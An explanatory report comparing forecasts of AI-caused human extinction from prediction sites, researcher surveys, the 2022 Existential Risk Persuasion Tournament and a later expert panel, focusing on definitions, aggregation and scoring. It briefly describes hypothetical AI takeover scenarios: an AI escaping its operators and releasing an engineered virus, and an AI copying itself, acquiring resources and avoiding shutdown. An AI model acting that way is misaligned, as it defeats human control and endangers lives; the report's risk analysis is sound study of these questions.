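# AI extinction forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold compared with researcher surveys and superforecaster tournaments

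## Three ways of putting a number on AI extinction

Forecasts of AI extinction are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity, usually by a fixed year. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so every published figure rests on judgment. The figures come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and users of Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can post predictions on many topics.

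Forecasting tournaments, prediction sites and researcher surveys give different estimates. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the results of the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records on short-range questions, and 3% among domain experts, who were recruited for their knowledge of AI. On Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) covers the same outcome and is open to anyone. Its combined forecast was 2% in late October 2025. The median researcher in large surveys gives about 5%, but for a different question, which covers extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and has no end date.

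The estimates of 0.38%, 2%, 3% and 5% come from groups that answered in different years and under different rules, and the surveyed researchers were judging a different event. The figures therefore don't measure a single quantity, even though the website's crowd falls numerically between the skeptical generalists and the worried specialists.

### Surveys, tournaments and open platforms

A survey collects each person's answer once. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The respondents earned nothing extra for being right and did not have to defend their answers. A survey offers breadth and access to people who know the technology firsthand, but Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI research may lack skill at forecasting.

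A tournament keeps people at the task for longer and rewards them for doing it well. In the XPT, 169 forecasters worked in teams from June through October 2022, wrote out their reasons, and competed for prizes that depended on both accuracy and persuasiveness. Of these, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts gave figures for AI extinction. Organizers of such tournaments hope that people will drop weak arguments once somebody has answered them. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

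Anyone can join an open platform and update their forecast at any time. Metaculus users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a single figure called the community prediction. Manifold users buy and sell shares in an outcome with play money, and the market price of a share serves as the probability. Unlike survey and tournament results, these figures can stay current. But the participants are self-selected, and questions about remote events can attract very few of them, such as the 76 people behind the 2% figure on Metaculus.

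Timing could explain part of any gap between the XPT and Metaculus figures. The XPT forecasters stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Metaculus figure dates from three years later.

### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

In public discussion, "p(doom)", the probability of doom, often covers several outcomes. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the phrase in his title from an AI researcher and asked which outcomes could be similarly bad. Survey results depend partly on how respondents answer that question. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents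 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Two respondents with identical views about the future can give different answers if only one of them thinks permanent rule by machines would be that bad.

In this report, *AI extinction* means, as in the XPT, that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000. *AI catastrophe* means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. *Disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not it dies out.

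Suppose that in 2070, with nine billion people alive, an AI system escapes its operators' control and releases an engineered virus that kills two billion people in eighteen months. Governments then find the system and destroy it. This counts as a catastrophe because 22% of humanity has died within five years. It does not count as extinction, or as disempowerment, since the survivors are back in charge. If governments never regained control, it would be both a catastrophe and disempowerment. If the two billion deaths were instead spread evenly over twenty years, about 500 million people would die in any five-year period, under 7% of those alive, and the event would not count as a catastrophe despite the same death toll. Extinction would require the deaths of all but about 5,000 of the nine billion.

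In the XPT, the median forecast for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts, roughly four to six times their medians for extinction. Comparing the superforecasters' catastrophe figure (2.13%) with the experts' extinction figure (3%) would give the false impression that the two groups nearly agree.

The surveyed researchers' 5% raises a similar problem because it covers disempowerment as well as extinction. The combined outcome is at least as likely as extinction alone, and may be much more likely. A researcher who answers 5% might put extinction itself at 4% or at 0.1%.

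Forecasts also vary with the cause and end date specified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median forecasts for extinction by 2100 from any cause of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts across all the tournament's fields. The AI experts' median for AI extinction was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. A *matched comparison* is one between groups that forecast the same outcome, cause and end date. Unlike the survey figure, the XPT and Metaculus figures for 2100 meet this definition, though they come from different years.

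### Medians, means and conditions

Anyone reporting a group's forecast also has to combine the answers into one number, and the choice of method can affect that number more than the differences between groups do. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 19.3%.

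Real crowds can look like that. In January 2025, when 44 people had forecast on it, Metaculus' page for the extinction question showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. If all 44 forecasts counted equally, the upper half of the crowd must have averaged at least 37%. So a headline figure of 1% came from a group in which a sizable minority, some of them perhaps not serious, thought extinction quite likely. The median protects a summary from jokers and typing errors, since it ignores how far out the extreme answers lie. For the same reason it discards whatever a well-informed minority might know. Neither summary is the correct one, but comparing one group's median with another's mean is an error, and with answers this skewed it can be a twentyfold error. (A Manifold price is neither of the two. Traders who stake more move it more.)

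The other trap is the unspoken "if". A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens, and an unconditional one makes no such assumption. Write *E* for extinction and *A* for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor across the board. The two kinds of probability are then related by

P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A),

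where P(E | A) reads "the probability of *E* given *A*".

After the XPT, its organizers asked participants some conditional questions in a follow-up survey. Among the 78 superforecasters who responded, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The same people's unconditional median for AI extinction had been 0.225%. For the domain experts, the two figures were 6% and 2%. If the risk of extinction without AGI were negligible, those pairs would imply a chance of AGI by 2070 of about 23% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. These implied figures are rough, since medians need not multiply the way one person's probabilities do, and the follow-up question left out the 5,000-person threshold. Still, two people's forecasts can look four times as far apart as they are if one assumes AGI arrives and the other averages over every future they think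 possible.

### The estimate of September 2026

These were specialists' quibbles until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Headlines soon repeated the number, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers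 was already drafting an essay on the subject, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), when it became a hot topic so suddenly that he had to start again.

For scale, the median AI expert in the XPT had given 1.1% for extinction by 2050, a much longer span than Hubinger's decade.

Later accounts changed the estimate. Hubinger's post attached no condition to the figure, but the summary line on Maxwell's article gave it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", which added a condition and dropped the "more than". The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated "within the next decade" as "by 2030", cutting ten years to about four.

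Shendruk mainly complained that nobody had measured or calculated anything. She called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and added that pooling many experts' hunches only yields one more baseless number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that a stated probability implies expertise, when no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Some people who give these numbers would concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, recently gave a range of 10% to 20% and, as Scribner reports, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

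The critics are right that no frequency data support any of these figures, including the tournament's, but the differences between the figures still matter. Gowers points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a program that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million lives in expectation if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, and about 25 million if the experts' 3% is. Governments and funders who decline to name a number still have to decide how much funding such a program should get, and in doing so they act as if the probability fell within some range.

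### What makes a superforecaster

Superforecasters have the best claim to an answer for Gold because they all have a track record. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 2011 and 2015, in a competition sponsored by the US intelligence community, Tetlock and colleagues collected probabilities from thousands of volunteers on political and economic questions, most of which would resolve within about a year. They scored the answers as the outcomes came in and gave the title to roughly the top 2% each year, regardless of credentials. The standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

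The method needs a clear question, a deadline, and someone to wait for the outcome. For the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic", as the economist Tim Harford puts it in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). If humanity is extinct by 2100, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% will earn a penalty of about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% a penalty of 0.0009, a gap far too small to tell skill from luck on a single question.

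Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to get round this. AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of 10% of the world's population, and the smaller harms are events that people can observe and score. Harford gives the project's current probabilities of AI killing about a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The 2050 range includes the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.73% for AI catastrophe by that year and only just excludes the domain experts' median of 5%.

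It is therefore an assumption that skill on one-year questions carries over to questions about 2100, and the early evidence for it is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on them. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across all participants, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk.

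## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When people say that platform figures fall "in between", they usually mean between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3% for AI extinction by 2100. The 3% is the median of only 29 answers, so it matters who the respondents were and what incentive they had to answer carefully.

### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others. When the organizers looked for earlier estimates of AI risk, they found definitions that ranged from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. They spent about six months writing their own.

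Of the 169 forecasters, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar's post reverses these numbers, which can't be right, since its table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters.) The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Fields with more questions got more experts. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, while there were only about ten specialists in nuclear war.

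Participants first forecast alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had forecast and could revise once more. Across all the stages, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

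All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could answer the rest if they liked.

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For the short-range questions, the organizers put money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule (the Brier score is one example), under which people maximize their expected payment by stating what they really believe. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, and Karger remarked that it is hard to make anyone care about winning $10 for a forecast that far off.

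### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each forecaster gave their own probability, a guess at the superforecasters' answer and a guess at the experts' answer, and only the two guesses counted toward the score.

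Suppose the median forecasts on a question are 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Ana believes the risk is 10%, but she guesses that the medians are 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. Her errors are 0.1 and 1 percentage points, or 1.1 in total. Ben believes the risk is 0.4%, and he guesses 0.4% for superforecasters and 10% for experts, for a total error of 7 points. If the smaller total wins (a simplification of any real scoring formula), Ana wins. Their own forecasts don't affect the result, even though Ana's is far from both medians and Ben's matches one of them exactly.

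Whether this is a popularity contest depends on whose answers people have to predict. If Ana expects the other forecasters to be sensible and well informed, her best guess at their answer will be close to her best guess at the truth, and the organizers can pay her for it within months. This doesn't work if the target is badly chosen. Karger's example is predicting the answer of a random person in New York City, where the best guess on a hard question might be 50% regardless of the truth.

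An experiment supports the method on short-range questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives and scored them once the outcomes were known. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experiment had 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. One group gave opinions without a reward, one earned money for being right, and one earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. The experiment can't be repeated now on questions about 2100 because their outcomes aren't known.

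Reciprocal scoring also has a weakness that matters for AI in particular. It rewards forecasters only for knowledge they expect the target group to share. If Ana has noticed something about AI systems that convinces her the risk is 10%, and she knows that almost nobody else has noticed it, she scores best by predicting what the others will say without that knowledge.

The rewards for long-range forecasts depended on forecasters' guesses about other people's forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the forecasters' own probabilities were not incentivized, and the commonly quoted medians, including the 0.38% and the 3%, summarize those probabilities. Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivized, in contrast to those in surveys of experts, but this is true only of the guesses about others. Because they were not incentivized, the quoted medians resemble survey answers, although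 they come from people who had months to think and had to explain themselves to a team.

### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the median forecasts for AI extinction and AI catastrophe. The bottom two rows cover the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
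|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (29 on extinction, 30 on catastrophe) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and about 8 times by 2100. While the ratio shrinks over longer horizons, the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Karger recommends using ratios when multiplying a probability by the damage a disaster would do, and percentage points when trying to get a risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 5%.

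The very small figures deserve some suspicion. A forecast of 0.0001% is one in a million, and Karger concedes that there is hardly any research on whether people can tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion one. (Members of the public, asked separately, changed their answers enormously when the format of the question changed.)

Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. For 2100, the result is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. These are close, which suggests that the groups mostly disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The written arguments that Hadshar summarizes also covered whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that millions of people live in remote places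 and that an AI would have little reason to spend effort hunting them down. Those with high forecasts replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means. But if the two groups give similar odds that a catastrophe would kill everyone, the argument about remote survivors can't explain much of the eightfold gap between their extinction forecasts.

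The median forecasts for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 were about 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts across all fields, a much smaller relative gap than the 1% and 6% they gave for extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they put nuclear extinction at only 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for AI. The large gaps between the two groups were on risks with no historical base rate. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, where the frequency of past events provides a base rate, both groups gave about 0.004%. This agreement counts against the idea that experts simply handle small probabilities badly.

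The two groups also expected fairly similar progress in AI. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

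### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

In the follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median forecast from 0.225% to 1% and the domain experts' from 2% to 6%. Extending the date from 2100 to 2200 raised the medians further, to 3% and 7%. With both changes, the experts' median was a little over twice the superforecasters', down from almost nine times.

The survey also covered *transformative* AI, defined as any AI that raises world output in some year above 115% of the highest level in any earlier year. Assuming such AI is developed, superforecasters again gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and experts gave 3% and 5%.

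The superforecasters' answer doesn't fit well with their growth forecast. If the chance of such a boom by 2070 is at most 3%, and the risk of extinction given a boom is 1%, then booms contribute at most 0.03 percentage points to the 0.225% risk. Almost nine-tenths of the risk would have to come from futures with no boom by 2070. Superforecasters may believe that AI could kill everyone without first transforming the economy, but it seems at least as likely that people don't keep small probabilities consistent across questions. Multiplying medians may also explain some of the mismatch.

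### The best reciprocal scorers

Hadshar reports that within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The difference was large among AI experts, where the best-scoring fifth put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the median for superforecasters as a whole. If skill at predicting others' answers is a guide to long-range accuracy, 0.24% represents the expert view better than 3% does, and most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters disappears.

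But that fifth consists of five people. The superforecasters' higher scores also don't show much about their judgment of AI. They beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know each other's opinions. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues add that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. That would have lowered their scores, but someone could misjudge other people's forecasts and still be right about AI.

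### Who took part

The organizers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to spread the word. They also posted an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. The call asked readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. About 500 people applied to take part as experts. Two analysts independently reviewed each applicant's publications and work history to decide whether the applicant qualified as an expert, and a third settled disagreements.

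About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The 42% covers experts in every field. Still, it makes it hard to treat the 3% as the opinion of AI researchers in general, since attendees have probably heard the case for AI risk many times and may have chosen their careers because of it. Karger accepts much of this criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that the experts were a convenience sample and perhaps younger than the people one usually thinks of as experts. A better design would sample from a defined population, as the large surveys of AI authors do.

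Selection may also have skewed the groups in other directions. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and the risks weren't real, so the superforecasters who took part may be more worried than superforecasters generally. For such reasons, Karger objects to averaging the two groups' forecasts and assuming the truth lies somewhere in the middle, since both could be too high or both too low.

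Some participants who commented on the announcement complained that the work was exhausting and their teammates' notes were hasty. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory, and described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Elsewhere online, one participant who had apparently been counted as a superforecaster said they were not one. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

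Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, agreed that the quality varied and compared the worst of them to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Other exchanges were excellent. Karger argued in defense that no earlier study had got this much effort out of experts and superforecasters on these subjects, and that a critic can always say participants should have spent longer. As for loose selection, a few people wrongly labeled as superforecasters would hardly move a median of 88 answers, but a few badly chosen AI experts among 29 could matter more.

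The tournament lost 19% of its superforecasters and 51% of its experts before it ended. The final AI medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include the last answers of people who had already left. Karger thinks the dropout did little harm to the medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds, but calls it a big problem for measuring persuasion.

### Why discussion did not close the gap

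Between the private first round and the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap between the groups halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from about 12 to 8. Karger puts little weight on the change. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't after months of conversation, and the experts may have been responding to the news.

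The format probably made persuasion harder than necessary. Participants argued in comment threads rather than on calls, and they split their attention among dozens of questions. Some exchanges made no progress because one side offered no argument to examine. Karger recalled that some experts based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and that superforecasters replied that this was one man's opinion, not evidence. One former participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

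Karger and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation, which is that people may mostly look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. If both sides had weighed evidence as probability theory prescribes (as "Bayesian" reasoners), sharing all their evidence for four months should have brought them closer together. Karger and colleagues note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, where the forecasts could soon be checked.

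When the organizers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups' short-range forecasts hardly differed. This fits the explanation above, but it would also arise if the worried participants expected AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans, since they would then have no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. Because the forecasts were so similar, the tournament could do very little to settle the two sides' argument.

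Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. Karger reads this as a sign of a general belief about how fragile the world is, though it could also reflect a view that AI would make the other dangers worse. If participants mainly disagree about fragility, an argument about AI alone won't reduce the disagreement much.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

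One possible objection is that the XPT participants had not engaged enough with AI. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them as able advocates.

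For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. The definition is broader than AI extinction, but it excludes some forms of disempowerment, such as machines taking permanent control while leaving a large, prosperous human population in place.

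The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The other side's arguments apparently had very little effect. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the greater attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

Because the organizers picked people for their disagreement, these medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts at large, and the difference between the 20% here and the XPT's 3% doesn't show that expert estimates rose. The project is useful because it weakens the complaint about effort. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persists because people don't understand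 each other. Spending 1,000 hours instead of 80 might still resolve it, but Karger sees no sign that it would.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that if it happened, their forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without such a finding. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place.

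The skeptics and the concerned group came much closer over longer periods. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of a wider set of bad outcomes that included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement is about how soon the danger would come, and the narrowing of the XPT ratios between 2030 and 2100 looks like a milder form of the same pattern.

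Rosenberg and colleagues trace this disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

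Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last finding. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, because precedent counts against the prediction. Another answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably weak. The second argument is reasonable, but superforecasters earned those records on questions where the recent past is generally a good guide, and the two sides disagree about whether that skill extends to a break with the past.

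### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Of the 172 questions in the XPT, 38 had resolved, including four on AI benchmarks. For each of those four, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability the two groups had given to the result that AI systems achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
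| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, since all four came from the same unexpectedly rapid progress in AI, so multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, would overstate the evidence. Treated as a single surprise, the outcomes favor the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is useful but far from decisive evidence.

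Superforecasters and domain experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A different group of experts forecast AI progress. They also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'.

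The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants in either group failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports quoting medians, at least for short-range questions.

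This evidence suggests that the AI experts are somewhat better than the superforecasters at judging near-term AI progress. The results don't show whose forecasts for 2100, including those of AI extinction, are more reliable, because accuracy on these questions hardly correlated with beliefs about long-range risk.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of this at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

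## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025–2026

The XPT's 3% dates from October 2022 and came from only 29 AI experts, all of whom had applied to take part. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more experts and newer answers. About once a month, the institute sends five or six forecasting questions to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and it plans to continue for at least three years.

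### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys, or waves: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Some people skip waves. The second wave had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

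The institute began recruiting for LEAP with lists of people whom a policymaker might consult, whereas for the XPT it had advertised and screened applicants. The lists included the most-cited AI researchers, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, contributors to leading AI models, and staff at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invitees recommend colleagues. The panel's computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations, and 20 of its industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

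The lists for the four fields held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, about 7%, completed a survey. The remaining 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28% of respondents compared with 14% of the original invitees, while employees of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% compared with 18%.

Murphy and colleagues define ties to effective altruism broadly, including anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement or whose work centers on AI safety or existential risk. In the XPT, 42% of experts across all fields met the narrower test of having attended an effective altruism meetup, so the movement's share of experts is probably a good deal smaller in LEAP than in the XPT.

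To correct for uneven response, the researchers weight the answers so that the panel resembles the experts originally invited. If they adjusted only for affiliation with effective altruism, each affiliated expert would count as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. They also adjust for age, experience, gender, continent, education and lab employment. The weighting hardly changed the results of the first three waves, but those waves covered topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and working hours. Views on AI catastrophe may depend much more on whether someone belongs to a movement that has long worried about it, so weighting may have a larger effect on later questions about risk.

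LEAP's "experts" are also a more varied group than the XPT's AI experts, since they include economists and policy staff. Murphy and colleagues looked for differences between the expert groups, such as economists being more doubtful about AI progress than industry staff. They found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, when chance alone would produce about 5%. With 60 to 120 people in each group, they could have missed moderate differences. Still, the experts' professions explained very little of the wide disagreement among them.

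### How the surveys work

Panelists answer on their own and explain their forecasts in writing, whereas XPT participants spent months working in teams and trying to persuade each other. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or roughly eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey. The LEAP forecasts are therefore quicker judgments than the XPT's, but they come from a more carefully chosen group of experts.

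Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters earn $1,000. Both groups can also win prizes for well-argued explanations and for accuracy, which is measured with proper scoring rules. When a question has no checkable answer, the institute either scores it with a method like the XPT's reciprocal scoring or leaves it unscored.

The main advantage over a single survey is that the institute can ask the same people a question again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. If a fresh sample gives a higher number than last year's, the cause could be new evidence or new respondents. LEAP's membership isn't perfectly stable, since the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but only 4% between the second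 and the third.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Several LEAP questions ask for a forecast that assumes AI progress follows a particular scenario through the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reproduce the full scenario descriptions, which cover what AI *can* do by then, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than the professional's 2025 salary.

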